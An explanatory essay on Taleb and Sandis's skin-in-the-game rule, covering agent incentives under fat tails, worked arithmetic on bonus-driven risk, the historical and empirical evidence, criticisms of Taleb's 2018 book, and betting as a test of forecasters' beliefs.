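# Skin in the Game: Taleb's Rule That Those Who Decide Should Bear the Downside

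## What does the skin-in-the-game rule say, and how is it supposed to work?

Having "skin in the game" means having something of one's own to lose. The expression comes from business and gambling, though its exact origin is uncertain. As a rule, it means that people who make decisions or give advice should face real loss if the decision or advice turns out badly. Its best-known advocate is Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Lebanese-American writer on probability who traded options before he became a professor of risk engineering at New York University. He developed the rule with Constantine Sandis, a philosopher of action then at Oxford Brookes University.

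In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2014) argued that anyone involved in an action that could harm others, "even probabilistically", should have to face "some damage". They held that this heuristic, or rule of thumb, applies "regardless of context" and is "certainly necessary" but "perhaps not sufficient". The text had circulated as a preprint since October 2013 (Taleb and Sandis, 2013).

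"Some damage" is a loose standard. Taleb (2013) set a stricter one in *Skin in the Game*, a recorded talk at Stanford, where he said that a trader who can lose his clients' money should face "the same risk" as they do. The two standards can give different results, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Agents, principals and rare disasters

In economics, an agent is someone who acts on another person's behalf or at that person's risk, and the other person is the principal. A fund manager is an agent, and the saver is his principal. A taxpayer who covers a bank's losses is also a principal in this wide sense, though he never hired a banker. When the agent takes a share of the gains and somebody else pays for the losses, the agent has reason to take more risk than he would with his own money, a tendency called moral hazard.

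By 2014, economists had been writing about this for forty years. Taleb and Sandis thought their colleagues had missed the combination of moral hazard with fat tails. A quantity is fat-tailed when a few extreme events dominate its total. Among a thousand strangers, for example, one billionaire can have more wealth than the other 999 combined, while the tallest person barely affects the group's total height. Taleb and Sandis hold that economic variables are extremely fat-tailed.

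Ordinary past data reveal little about such quantities. Taleb's technical book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), gives the example of someone who plans a levee for the worst flood on record. That flood exceeded every earlier one, so a levee planned the same way the year before would have been too low. Averages can mislead too. If the distribution behind the "80-20" rule is reversed so that all the extreme surprises are losses, more than 90 percent of the results will look better than the true average, according to Taleb and Sandis. A principal who judges his agent by results will therefore usually see a sample that makes the agent look better than he is.

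The agent may not know the odds of disaster either. He does know, as they point out, which disasters would leave him unharmed.

### Deterrence and the filter effect

Exposure to loss is supposed to help in two ways. Taleb and Sandis explain the difference in a footnote, where they distinguish "crooks of randomness" from the "fooled of randomness", terms they credit to Nicolas Tabardel.

The crooks knowingly hide a risk and profit from doing so. If they have to share the loss, hiding the risk is no longer profitable, so they stop fairly soon. This is deterrence, the standard remedy in economics. Its premise, which National Review quoted from a 2011 op-ed by Taleb, is that "people do not consciously wish to harm themselves".

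Some people do not know they are taking bad risks. A manager who sincerely believes that house prices cannot fall will not change course just because his own savings are in the fund. But when prices do fall, he loses his savings too, and with them the means to take the same risk again. This is the filter effect: over time, bad risk-takers' own losses put them out of action. The paper's example is a bad driver. He shares the danger of the road with the people he endangers, so sooner or later he leaves the road and "stops killing others". In probability, an absorbing state is a condition, such as ruin or death, from which there is no return. Without skin in the game only the principal has one, and the rule gives the agent one too.

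Deterrence can prevent the first accident, but only if the agent understands what he is risking. The filter works even if he is ignorant or dishonest, but it removes him only after an accident, and his removal helps only if there are enough survivors and enough further rounds. The filter is therefore slow where losses come once in a generation, and too late where the first loss is final.

Another footnote describes a case in which the first mechanism fails. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate had studied overconfident chief executives who put a disproportionate amount of their own wealth into their companies. Taleb and Sandis concede that such executives can take *more* risk because they have skin in the game. They answer that an executive with a poor grasp of risk also has a higher chance of personal ruin. This is the filter again, and it does little to help the shareholders.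 The case is presumably one reason for the qualifier "perhaps not sufficient".

### Hammurabi's builder and the inspector

Taleb and Sandis's main example of deterrence is the code of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, which is about 3,800 years old. The Ancient History Sourcebook reprints its laws on builders in L. W. King's translation. If a badly built house collapses and kills its owner, the builder is put to death. If it kills the owner's son, the builder's son is put to death. If it kills a slave, the builder owes the owner a slave. If it ruins goods, he must compensate the owner and rebuild the house at his own expense. Taleb and Sandis cite the first of these provisions and call it "the best risk-management rule ever".

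The argument for the rule is that a builder knows more about a house's weak points than any inspector. A builder who wants to save money will cut corners where nobody looks, and the foundation is the best place for that. More inspectors don't solve the problem, because each of them has to find what the builder has hidden. If the builder will suffer for a collapse, he has a reason to use his knowledge to make the house safe, so the rule doesn't depend on anyone finding the flaw. The builder doesn't need to know a great deal for this to work. In the Stanford talk, Taleb allowed that the builder may not know much about the risks, only "a lot more than the inspector".

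Taleb and Sandis conclude from this that no method of risk management can replace skin in the game where risks are opaque and the agent knows more than the principal. They seem right that nothing can replace it, but that is no reason to dismiss inspectors, who may still catch a builder who is merely incompetent and doesn't know that his foundation is weak.

The rule has been praised more than the historical evidence supports. C. H. W. Johns, the Cambridge Assyriologist whose commentary accompanies the translation, wrote that no evidence survives on how the Babylonians carried out these death penalties. The code shows that a king had the idea, but we don't know whether it made Babylonian houses any sturdier. Taleb's modern example, for which he gave no figures, is a story that a reader sent him from Brazil, where somebody reportedly lowered the rate of helicopter crashes by making the engineers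 take a half-hour flight once a month, at random.

### What the agent is paid to do

The mathematical part of the paper grew out of Taleb's writing on the financial crisis. In *How bank bonuses let us all down*, a *Financial Times* article, Taleb (2009) compared a banker who makes a sound dollar a year with one who makes two through complicated trades that are bound to fail now and then, losing everything they made and more. The second banker looks better, collects bonuses for seven or eight years, and returns nothing when the losses arrive. An option lets its holder profit from a price move without sharing in the loss if the price goes the other way. The holder normally pays for this, but the banker does not, so traders call his arrangement a free option. A year later, in *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?*, Taleb (2010) argued that a manager on a yearly bonus therefore has an incentive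 to put off the loss and none to maximise profits.

Taleb and Sandis turned this into a formula. Time runs in periods, each with a gain or a loss, and the result of one period has no influence on the next. The agent receives a fraction γ (gamma) of every gain. He pays nothing towards a loss, but the first loss costs him his job. Write F for the chance that a period is good and E⁺ for the average gain in a good period. The chance of exactly *k* good periods followed by a bad one is then Fᵏ(1 − F), and the average number of good periods before the first bad one comes to F/(1 − F). Over a long horizon the agent can therefore expect, in total, about

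γ × E⁺ × F/(1 − F).

The agent's pay depends on the probability of a loss, through F, but not on the size of the loss. He can therefore raise his pay by making losses rarer, even if each becomes so large that the business loses money on average.

Two invented strategies illustrate this. Strategy A has a 60 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 40 percent chance of losing 1. Strategy B has a 95 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 5 percent chance of losing 25. In both, the agent takes 20 percent of gains, the typical performance fee at hedge funds according to *Hedge and Mutual Funds' Fees and the Separation of Private Investments* (2012).

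| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of good periods before the first loss | 1.5 | 19 |
| Agent's expected pay, sharing gains only | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Principal's expected total before fees | +0.5 | −6 |
| Agent's expected result, also bearing 20% of losses | +0.1 | −1.2 |

The principal's result is the average gains minus the one loss that ends the run, which comes to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for A and 19 − 25 = −6 for B. An agent who shares only in the gains earns more than twelve times as much from B, so he prefers it even though it ruins his principal. If he also bears 20 percent of the losses, his result is a fifth of the principal's, so he ranks the strategies as the principal would and picks A.

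The threat of dismissal makes things worse here. If the agent kept his job whatever happened, he would earn 0.12 per period from A and 0.19 from B, so the temptation to choose B would be modest. Dismissal at the first loss makes it overwhelming, because it punishes the frequency of losses regardless of their size. The principal can't easily detect the problem, because strategy B has about a 60 percent chance of showing ten good periods in a row, compared with about 0.6 percent for the honest strategy A. Hedge funds have a safeguard called the high-water mark, under which a manager must make up past losses before he earns further fees, but it has no effect in this example because the manager has already left.

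With these numbers, an agent who bears 5 percent of losses still expects 2.55 from B and only 0.25 from A. He prefers A only if he bears about 15 percent or more. "Some damage", taken literally, is therefore not enough, but Taleb's spoken version, the same risk as the client, would be. The agent must also be able to pay. If he bears a fifth of a loss of 25, he owes 5, which is more than the 3.8 he will have collected in fees by then on average. The last row of the table shows only deterrence, which requires an agent who knows that B has a 5 percent chance of failing. An agent who believes that B never fails will choose it even with his own money in it, and the rule can only filter him out.

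So far the stakes have stayed constant, but in practice a run of good results attracts more money. Taleb and Sandis extend the model to an exposure that grows for as long as the agent survives. They illustrate this with IndyMac, an American mortgage lender whose risks kept increasing until it failed in the subprime crisis. If the sum under management in the invented example grows by 4 percent after every good period, the agent's expected pay from B rises from 3.8 to about 15.8, and the principal's expected loss rises from 6 to 25. Strategy A hardly changes, since its runs are too short for growth to matter. The loss now tends to arrive when the most money is at stake.

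The model is simplified, since real managers survive some losses and one year's results do affect the next. This matters little for the central point, because any scheme that pays for gains and never charges for losses ignores the size of the loss. To give a rough sense of scale, Taleb and Sandis compare American investors and corporate managers between 2000 and 2010. They estimate that investors did up to two trillion dollars worse in the stock market than they would have in cash or treasury bills, while managers received more than four hundred billion dollars in compensation. These totals are consistent with the argument but don't test it, because they don't show how much of the loss came from hidden risk.

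### The moral argument

Taleb and Sandis call the rule morally mandatory, not just a way to design better bonuses. They trace it to an idea of symmetry that they find in some of the oldest moral codes. They cite the *lex talionis* ("eye for an eye") of Exodus and the command in Leviticus to love one's neighbour as oneself. They also cite the Silver Rule of Isocrates and Hillel (do not do to others what you would not want done to you), the Golden Rule, which states the same idea positively, and Immanuel Kant's demand that one act only on principles one could will to be universal laws.

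They admit that every one of these is faulty as worded. Under a literal reading of the Golden Rule, someone who wants a kiss from a stranger should kiss the stranger. They want to keep the shared "spirit of symmetry", and they use it as a constraint on moral theories without offering their own. Whatever the right ethics or politics may be, they argue, one should be suspicious of anybody who uses it to justify keeping the benefits of a risk and passing the downside to someone else.

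The skin-in-the-game rule follows less directly from these older principles than the list suggests. Kant's formula and the Golden Rule are about how to treat people, and a careful surgeon can satisfy both without bearing any risk herself. They support a duty to bear risk only with the added premise, taken from economics, that decision-makers who bear none tend to treat people badly.

The paper then takes on moral luck, the puzzle of whether people can deserve blame for what they do not control. Two drivers are equally reckless, and one of them happens to kill a pedestrian. Has he done something worse? Taleb and Sandis attribute the answer "yes" to the philosopher Bernard Williams and the answer "no, both are guilty of reckless driving only" to followers of Kant, and they reject both. In their view certain kinds of reckless driving are as bad as manslaughter, whether or not anyone dies, because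 the driver has taken the risk of killing upon himself. (The attribution is shaky. Hartman, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, credits the two drivers to Thomas Nagel. Williams's own case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) recounts it, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a regret that no bystander could feel.)

Their position is close to one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Michael Zimmerman, that the driver who kills is responsible for more things than the other driver, but not to a higher degree. It implies that risk-takers can't use bad luck as an excuse if they could have foreseen it, even if they couldn't have predicted the particular accident. Someone who knows that one action in a thousand ends in tragedy may not perform thousands of them and cite the low odds each time. After a thousand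 such actions, the chance of at least one tragedy is 63 percent. The larger the possible harm, the lower its probability must be for the act to be acceptable.

Hammurabi's law punishes only the builder whose house falls, which seems to conflict with the idea that the lucky and the unlucky driver are equally bad. Taleb and Sandis don't explain how to resolve this, but the conflict disappears if we consider the builders when they make their decisions. Two builders who skimp on the same foundation face the same chance of the penalty, so in that sense the law treats them alike, even though only one is eventually punished.

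Luck aside, Taleb and Sandis sort conduct into three kinds. A person with no skin in the game takes the rewards of a risk and passes the downside to others, which they class as selfish. Most people, most of the time, have skin in their own game and that of their families, which is neither selfish nor altruistic. Some people accept a downside for the benefit of others, and so have skin in someone else's game. Taleb and Sandis reserve the words "heroes" and "saints" for this group, which includes the occasional journalist or scientist who risks a livelihood. The rule requires only the second kind of conduct. A person who ruins only himself by taking a foolish risk has acted wrongly but, in their view, not immorally.

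### Limits the authors set

How the rule applies depends a good deal on context, despite the phrase "regardless of context." Reputation, for example, counts as skin in the game. A surgeon whose mistakes are visible will lose future income because of them, so Taleb and Sandis see no need for a further penalty. They are concerned with cases where reputation is not enough, either because the gains are large enough to make up for a bad name or because the agent can shift the blame. Their example of the second is a bureaucrat whose errors surface years later, during someone else's term of office.

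The harm to the agent need not resemble the harm to the victim either. They cite a discussion in the Babylonian Talmud of what "an eye for an eye" could mean if the offender is already blind. A literal reading would let him blind others with impunity, so the rabbis took the phrase to mean compensation. The agent's penalty can be money, provided the sum is large enough to deter him.

Taleb and Sandis also say that people should use their own products if they need them. A cook should taste his food and a fund manager should be "maximally invested" in his fund, but a barber cannot cut his own hair, and the maker of a cancer drug should not take it unless he is ill. The rule is stricter for risks that threaten a whole system, where they say that certain people should never make certain decisions. Where decision-makers cannot be made to bear the downside, Taleb and Sandis would change the system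 so that errors do less damage, mainly by moving decisions to small, local governments whose officials feel shame in front of the people they harm.

Finally, they describe the rule as a private heuristic that needs no state. It is a bargain between willing people, in which I agree to buy your goods if you use them yourself, or to listen to your forecast if you stand to lose by it. This is hard to reconcile with their favourite example, a royal decree that carried the death penalty. The bargain also covers only people who can negotiate, such as a saver who can refuse a manager who keeps his own money elsewhere, or a client who can ask the builder to sleep in the house. It leaves out the pedestrian, who has no contract with the driver, and the taxpayer, who had none with the bank.

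## What did the 2018 book add, and which objections hold?

In *Skin in the Game: Hidden Asymmetries in Daily Life* (2018), Taleb extended the rule to politics, knowledge and survival. The typical victim in the book is the taxpayer who never agreed to back a bank. The book's ideas are loosely connected, and several do not depend on the rule. *Skin in the Review*, published in Law & Liberty, estimates that perhaps a third of the book concerns skin in the game and the asymmetries of the subtitle, and calls that third "interesting and true".

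### Extensions of the rule

Taleb uses "Bob Rubin trade" to mean collecting years of pay and leaving the losses to taxpayers. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, earned $120 million at Citigroup, according to City Journal's review. The government rescued the bank in 2008, and Rubin kept the money. This is another example of the banker's free option. Taleb blames the state because bailouts move the loss to taxpayers, but this is only partly right. Without a bailout, the bank's shareholders and lenders bear the loss, and the executive still keeps his past pay.

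The book also applies the filter effect to whole systems. Taleb argues that people learn little from mistakes, but that a system learns "by selecting those less prone to a certain class of mistakes" (quoted in Kling, *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*). If the worst restaurants in a town keep closing, the average meal improves even if no cook gets better. This is why Taleb praises entrepreneurs, who "fail for the rest of us". The argument holds only when failures are small and separate, as they are with restaurants. A large bank that fails can take well-run banks down with it.

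Taleb's attack on experts is the best-known part of the book. His "intellectual yet idiot" has good credentials and tells others how to live, but suffers no consequences when the advice fails. The rule gives a reason to discount such advice, but it can't show that the advice is wrong. Perezgonzalez (2018), in *Book Review*, applied the criticism to his own profession: academics publish, readers suffer the harm from acting on bad results, and nothing forces the academics to learn. He added that academics' careers depend on publishing work that gets attention. So academics do have something to lose, but they lose it when their work is ignored rather than when it is wrong.

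Taleb again recommends decentralisation where nobody can make decision-makers bear the downside of their decisions. He also predicts that a system without skin in the game "will eventually blow up and self-repair that way", if it survives. But decentralisation does little when one town's mistake harms the next town, as with a badly built dam or an epidemic.

### Ruin over time

Taleb's casino example, which City Journal retells, shows why a risk that looks acceptable once may be unacceptable as a habit. Suppose an evening of gambling carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything. If a hundred people each go once, about one is ruined and the other 99 are unaffected. If one person goes a hundred times, he has to avoid ruin every time, and his chance of doing so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After five hundred evenings, it is below 1 percent.

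An average can hide this. Suppose that each evening a gambler has a 99 percent chance of increasing his money by 5 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing all of it. His expected gain is nearly 4 percent an evening. After a hundred evenings, a large group of such gamblers would have on average about 48 times their original stake, but 63 percent of them would have nothing and the rest would have about 131 times their stake.

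In *Taleb's Curious Views On Probability*, the statistician William Briggs objected that everybody knows the difference between one gambler and a group, and he doubted that people often confuse the two when a lot of money is involved. He is right that the idea is old, because mathematicians have studied the gambler's ruin since the seventeenth century.

Taleb's conclusion is more doubtful than his arithmetic. In a passage Briggs quotes, he writes that "the presence of ruin does not allow cost-benefit analyses". But driving to work carries some chance of death. If that chance were one in ten million per trip, the risk over forty thousand trips would be about 0.4 percent, and most people would sensibly weigh that against a salary. The warning matters when the risk multiplied by the number of repetitions is no longer small.

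None of this depends on the rule, since a person with no principal or agent would need the same arithmetic. It is relevant to the rule only because an agent who collects a fee for each good evening can ignore the arithmetic.

### The minority rule and the Lindy effect

According to Taleb's minority rule, an inflexible group of perhaps 3 or 4 percent can set the norm for everyone. People who keep kosher will never drink non-kosher lemonade, but everyone else will drink either kind, so a producer who wants to make only one kind makes it kosher. This works if the inflexible people are spread across the market and serving them costs little extra.

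It is a good observation about choices, but it has little to do with exposure to loss. One of Taleb's examples is the spread of automatic cars, which people who can drive a manual can also drive, while many who learned on an automatic can't drive a manual. Nobody in that example bears a loss for making a bad decision. Law & Liberty's reviewer noted that the idea fits the book's subtitle better than its title, and that Taleb admits this.

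The Lindy effect concerns things that don't age as people do, such as books, ideas and technologies. The longer one of them has lasted, the longer its expected remaining life. This follows if lifetimes are fat-tailed, with the chance of lasting beyond age *t* falling in proportion to 1/*t*ᵅ, where α (alpha) is greater than 1. The expected remaining life at age *t* is then *t*/(α − 1). If α is 2, on average a book that has been in print for fifty years will stay in print for another fifty, and one that has been in print for a year will stay in print for one more.

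The formula alone does not justify Taleb's use of survival as evidence of quality. Perezgonzalez objected that the academic science Taleb despises has survived too, so by this standard it ought to count as rational. A defender could answer that survival is evidence only where failure would have meant elimination, and that universities shelter their members from elimination. Taleb seems to need this answer himself, because he complains that the same few families have held Florence's wealth for five centuries and wants the rich to face a real risk of losing their place. With this amendment, the Lindy effect does depend on skin in the game, but it becomes much harder to use, because one has to know what a tradition survived before treating its age as evidence.

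### Bankers with money at stake

Much of the criticism in hostile reviews is about the book's manner. The Economist's *Nassim Taleb explains the power of "skin in the game"* (2018) compared reading it to being stuck in a cab with a "cantankerous and over-opinionated driver". Law & Liberty's reviewer also accused Taleb of poor scholarship, saying that he misreads Pascal, Kant and Nozick. These may be good reasons not to read the book, but they don't affect the rule, because a banker's incentives don't depend on how someone describes them.

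A more serious objection is that exposure doesn't cure ignorance or overconfidence. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) compared the shareholdings of the chief executives of 95 American banks at the end of 2006 with the banks' results in the 2008 crisis. The median chief executive held shares and options worth about eight times his annual pay. If having more to lose made bankers careful, the banks whose chiefs had the largest stakes should have done best.

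Banks whose chief executives had more to gain from a rise in the share price did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how many dollars a chief executive would gain if his bank's share price rose by 1 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in that number, which on their logarithmic scale means nearly five times as many dollars, was associated with a stock return 9.6 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008. More than three-quarters of the executives reported no sales of shares, and a search for hedging transactions found none. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on his shares, and the median one lost $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the executives had probably believed in the risks they took.

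The result is less solid than it sounds, because the link with stock returns was not statistically significant when the stake was measured as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars. But no version of the test showed that larger stakes went with better results.

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) disputes the inference that people who lose so much can't have had bad incentives. It examines the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, which both collapsed in 2008. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January of that year, held shares worth $963 million at their peak and got $61 million for them. Yet between 2000 and 2008 his team took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, when its holdings at the start of 2000 had been worth roughly $800 million. Lehman's team took out about $1 billion, compared with initial holdings of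 roughly $600 million. No one had to return a bonus. Lehman's executives could do the Bob Rubin trade even though the government didn't bail out the bank.

Bebchuk and colleagues grant that the executives didn't foresee the collapse, or they would have sold everything. But they argue that pay based on short-term results rewarded gambling, whether or not the executives were consciously motivated by it. The executives at the two firms are therefore poor examples of bankers who were fully exposed and failed anyway. Short-term pay doesn't explain why, across 95 banks, chiefs with more at stake did worse than those with less, unless they had also cashed out more. So the objection holds against the claim that exposure works as a deterrent, as Taleb and Sandis half conceded in their footnote on overconfident executives. Their claim that exposure is necessary survives, because a bad result with skin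 in the game doesn't show that things go well without it.

Better evidence for the rule comes from nineteenth-century New England, where states had begun to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors. This limited the liability of bankers who married after the change. Bankers who had married earlier could lose more of their household's wealth if their bank failed. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) used this difference to compare bankers in the same region and business who had different amounts to lose.

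Banks whose managers had married after a law that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age. But the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen most, as one would expect if liability was the cause.

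The two studies probably reached opposite results because they measure different things. A block of shares gives a chief executive more to gain as well as more to lose, and its value can't fall below zero. The marriage laws changed only what a banker could lose. Taleb's rule is about the downside, so the New England study is the closer test, and its results supported the rule.

### How much exposure, and to what?

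In *Dead Weight*, his review for Skeptic magazine, Chris Edwards asked what "some price" means. He wondered whether a football coach who risks his players' brains should suffer concussions himself, or whether losing the game is enough. His objection is reasonable, because Taleb and Sandis require a penalty large enough to deter, which sets a minimum but no maximum.

Too high a penalty can do harm. Hammurabi's code prescribed cutting off a surgeon's hands for certain fatal operations. A surgeon under that law might well refuse to perform an operation that would save ninety of every hundred patients, and then all hundred would die.

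Taleb himself gives a milder modern case. If a patient dies a few weeks after seeing a doctor who prescribed no statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, the family can sue. If the drug causes gradual damage over twenty years, nobody will trace it to the doctor. Doctors therefore have a reason to overprescribe. One can reply, rightly it seems, that the problem is lopsided exposure, since the doctor can be sued for one kind of error and not for the other. But this doesn't help much in practice, because nobody can trace the second kind of harm. Taleb concedes that medicine can't be made symmetrical directly, and advises people who are only mildly ill to avoid treatment.

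A stake can also bias the person who holds it. American federal law bars judges from hearing a case in which they have a financial interest, however small. Taleb answers that a conflict of interest is harmless if it comes with a matching downside. For example, a fund manager who recommends a share he owns will lose along with his client if the share falls. But a judge who owns shares in the defendant gains when the defendant wins, whether or not the ruling is right.

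The distinction is sound, but it helps only when someone can tell a bad decision from an unwelcome one. Fining judges whenever a higher court overturned them would teach them to please the higher court. Taleb himself writes that people who depend on a superior's assessment "cannot be trusted for critical decisions". Judges are useful partly because they are protected from loss, so the claim that the rule applies "regardless of context" is too strong.

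### Libya and the emperor Julian

Taleb's favourite target in foreign policy is the 2011 Western intervention in Libya, whose supporters suffered no harm themselves when the country collapsed. The Economist replied that Taleb had no skin in that game either, while the people of Benghazi did and might have been slaughtered if NATO had stayed away. The reviewer added that not intervening in Rwanda had consequences too.

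Taleb's best defence is that someone who says "don't" imposes no risk on anybody. The rule as he and Sandis worded it covers actions that can harm others, and staying at home is not an action in that sense. This defence keeps him consistent, but it means the rule doesn't cover harm from doing nothing, which was the whole question in Benghazi. He also can't easily say that he was only giving an opinion, because he wrote that "if you do not take risks for your opinion, you are nothing". The charge works against Taleb's habit of dismissing people because they risk nothing, but it doesn't show whether the intervention was right. People in other Libyan cities had their lives at stake as well, and counting who is exposed doesn't settle which of them to listen to.

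Skeptic's other complaint is about Taleb's claim that prominent people once took more risks than ordinary citizens. Taleb cites the Roman emperor Julian, who died fighting the Persians in 363. Edwards asks why this death should impress anyone, and whether Lincoln ought to have picked up a rifle at Gettysburg. Taleb could answer that exposure doesn't have to mean combat, as the rabbis saw with the blind offender. Still, Julian is an awkward example. His presence on the campaign didn't stop him from leading his army deep into Persia. His death filtered out a reckless commander, but his successor had to surrender territory to get the army home.

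### When the agent cannot pay

Julian could lose only one life, however many soldiers he put in danger. Every agent's possible loss has a similar limit. Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they can't pay for all the harm they may cause, and the part they can't pay for doesn't deter them.

The manager choosing between A, which often loses a little, and B, which on rare occasions loses 25, preferred A once he had to bear 20 percent of losses as well as collecting 20 percent of gains. If he can lose at most 1, he chooses B again. He still expects 0.1 from A, because his share of its loss is only 0.2. Under B he owes 5 but pays 1, so he expects 3.8 − 1 = 2.8. A would be the better choice for him only if he could pay more than 3.7.

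Making B's rare loss larger shows how far the problem goes.

| Size of B's rare loss | Principal's expected total before fees | Agent's expected result, bearing 20% in full | Agent's expected result, losing at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −6 | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| 250 | −231 | −46.2 | 2.8 |
| 2,500 | −2,481 | −496.2 | 2.8 |

The last column doesn't change. Once the agent's share of the loss exceeds what he has, he is as indifferent to the size of the loss as he was when he paid none of it.

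Holding back the manager's pay helps, and Bebchuk and colleagues favour tying pay to long-term results. If he had to leave all his fees in the fund until the first loss, his expected result from B would drop from 2.8 to about 0.36. This is still more than the 0.1 he gets from A, because when the loss comes early he has not yet earned enough to cover his share.

The bank chiefs in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample lost a total of roughly $3 billion on their shares. Taleb and Sandis put the banks' losses in 2008 at around $4.7 trillion before bailouts. The two figures cover different sets of banks, but the gap is so wide that even if every chief executive had lost everything he owned, those losses would have been a tiny fraction of the damage. The rule is therefore weakest for the largest losses, which are the ones Taleb and Sandis designed it for.

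## What does a bet show, and can anyone bet on AI doom?

Taleb and Sandis would listen to a forecaster only if he stands to lose by being wrong. The simplest way to arrange that is a bet. A group of economists has long asked people to bet on their predictions, and some of them now ask this of people who expect AI to kill everyone.

### A tax on bullshit

Before the 2012 American election, Nate Silver, who ran a forecasting blog at the New York Times, put the odds at between 3 and 4 to 1 in favor of Barack Obama. He offered one of his critics a bet on the result. The paper's public editor, Margaret Sullivan, thought this inappropriate for a Times journalist and feared it would help critics paint him as partisan. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs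 someone with real knowledge, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

Tabarrok added that Silver didn't have to back Obama. If he believed his own odds, he should accept either side of a modest bet. Tabarrok proposed that the Times put part of Silver's salary in a blind trust, bet it at the odds his model implied, and pick the side at random. Silver wouldn't learn which side he had until after the election. He would have no reason to favour either candidate, and Tabarrok argued that he would have a strong interest in being accurate.

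The last part is doubtful. Suppose Silver announces 80 percent when the true chance is 60. At his odds, a ticket paying $100 if Obama wins costs $80 and is worth $60 on average, so he loses $20. The opposite ticket costs $20 and is worth $40, so he gains $20. If a coin toss decides which ticket he gets, the loss and gain cancel out on average, and the bad forecast costs him nothing. (A forecaster who dislikes risk would still prefer accurate odds, because they make his gains and losses vary least.) A bad forecast becomes expensive when an opponent can choose the side, so Silver's original offer was the better test.

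Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* raised the practical problem that most pundits never give a number anyone could bet on.

The betting norm did not come from Taleb. An Econlib (2013) post credits it to Tabarrok, Bryan Caplan, Robin Hanson and Julian Simon, the economist who won a bet on metal prices against the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1990. Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thought betting was for fools until he met Hanson. By the time of *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), he thought people who don't bet are "knaves". Taleb's rule is meant to protect people from risks that others impose on them, while the betting norm is meant to show who speaks honestly and accurately.

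In *What a Bet Shows*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan compares a single bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player may win by luck, and a betting record to a ranking. When he wrote it, he had won 14 bets out of 14. According to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan had won 24 in a row by early 2023.

The chance of winning all 24 bets would be about one in 17 million if they had been coin tosses, but 29 percent if each had a 95 percent chance of winning. A record of wins therefore shows little without the odds, just as ten good periods showed little about the fund manager who chose strategy B. One of Caplan's readers suggested that his real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets.

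A good record may not carry over to a new subject either. In January 2023 Caplan bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his economics exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had just scored a D on one. Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan put his chance of winning at 10 to 15 percent. He wrote that base rates had failed him, and, to his credit, he had made a bet that exposed the error.

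### Bets that don't reveal beliefs

A bet can be a hedge, so one can't interpret it without knowing what else the person owns or stands to lose, as the economics blogger Noah Smith explained in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). Smith had bet the economist Brad DeLong that American inflation would go above 5 percent by July 2015, and DeLong gave him 50 to 1. On its own, that bet might suggest that Smith put the chance above 2 percent, but he had also taken the opposite side with Patrick Chovanec, giving 25 to 1. If inflation stayed low, Smith broke even, and if it rose, he won the equivalent of 25 pizza dinners.

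Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily". He also rejected the economist Tyler Cowen's view that people's investments reveal their beliefs better, because there are far more possible futures than assets to buy. Both points seem right. Smith's trick needed two opponents who disagreed about the odds, and few people go to that trouble. Hedging is a bigger worry when the bet is about something that would change the bettor's whole life.

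### Taleb against the forecasters

Taleb rejects yes/no questions as a test of forecasting wherever the size of the event matters. His main opponent on this is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, who recruited and trained "superforecasters" for tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. The questions included whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013. On more than 400 questions over four years, Tetlock's programme had error scores 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. In 2022 Taleb and two colleagues dismissed the programme as a guide to extreme risks, calling it a "masquerade".

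Their mathematical point is sound. Write P(x) for the chance that a war kills more than *x* people. The wars that kill more than some threshold K contribute

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards,

to the average death toll. A yes/no bet on whether a war will pass the threshold tests only P(K). If P(x) falls in proportion to 1/*x*ᵅ, with α above 1, the total is K × P(K) × α/(α − 1). Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a war that kills more than a million. If α is 3, such wars add 150,000 deaths to the average. If α is 1.1, they add 1.1 million. A forecaster who says 10 percent is equally accurate in both cases. For pandemics, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put α well below 1, where the formula has no finite answer. (The world's population sets a limit on any real death toll, but a limit that high is little help.)

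In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) had already replied that nobody designed the tournaments to measure extremes. They conceded that training probably helps less and less as events become rarer. But they argued that Taleb needs probabilities too, because he admits that some warnings of catastrophe are frivolous, and separating those from the serious ones requires judging how likely each is. They asked what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 if early signs had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 percent.

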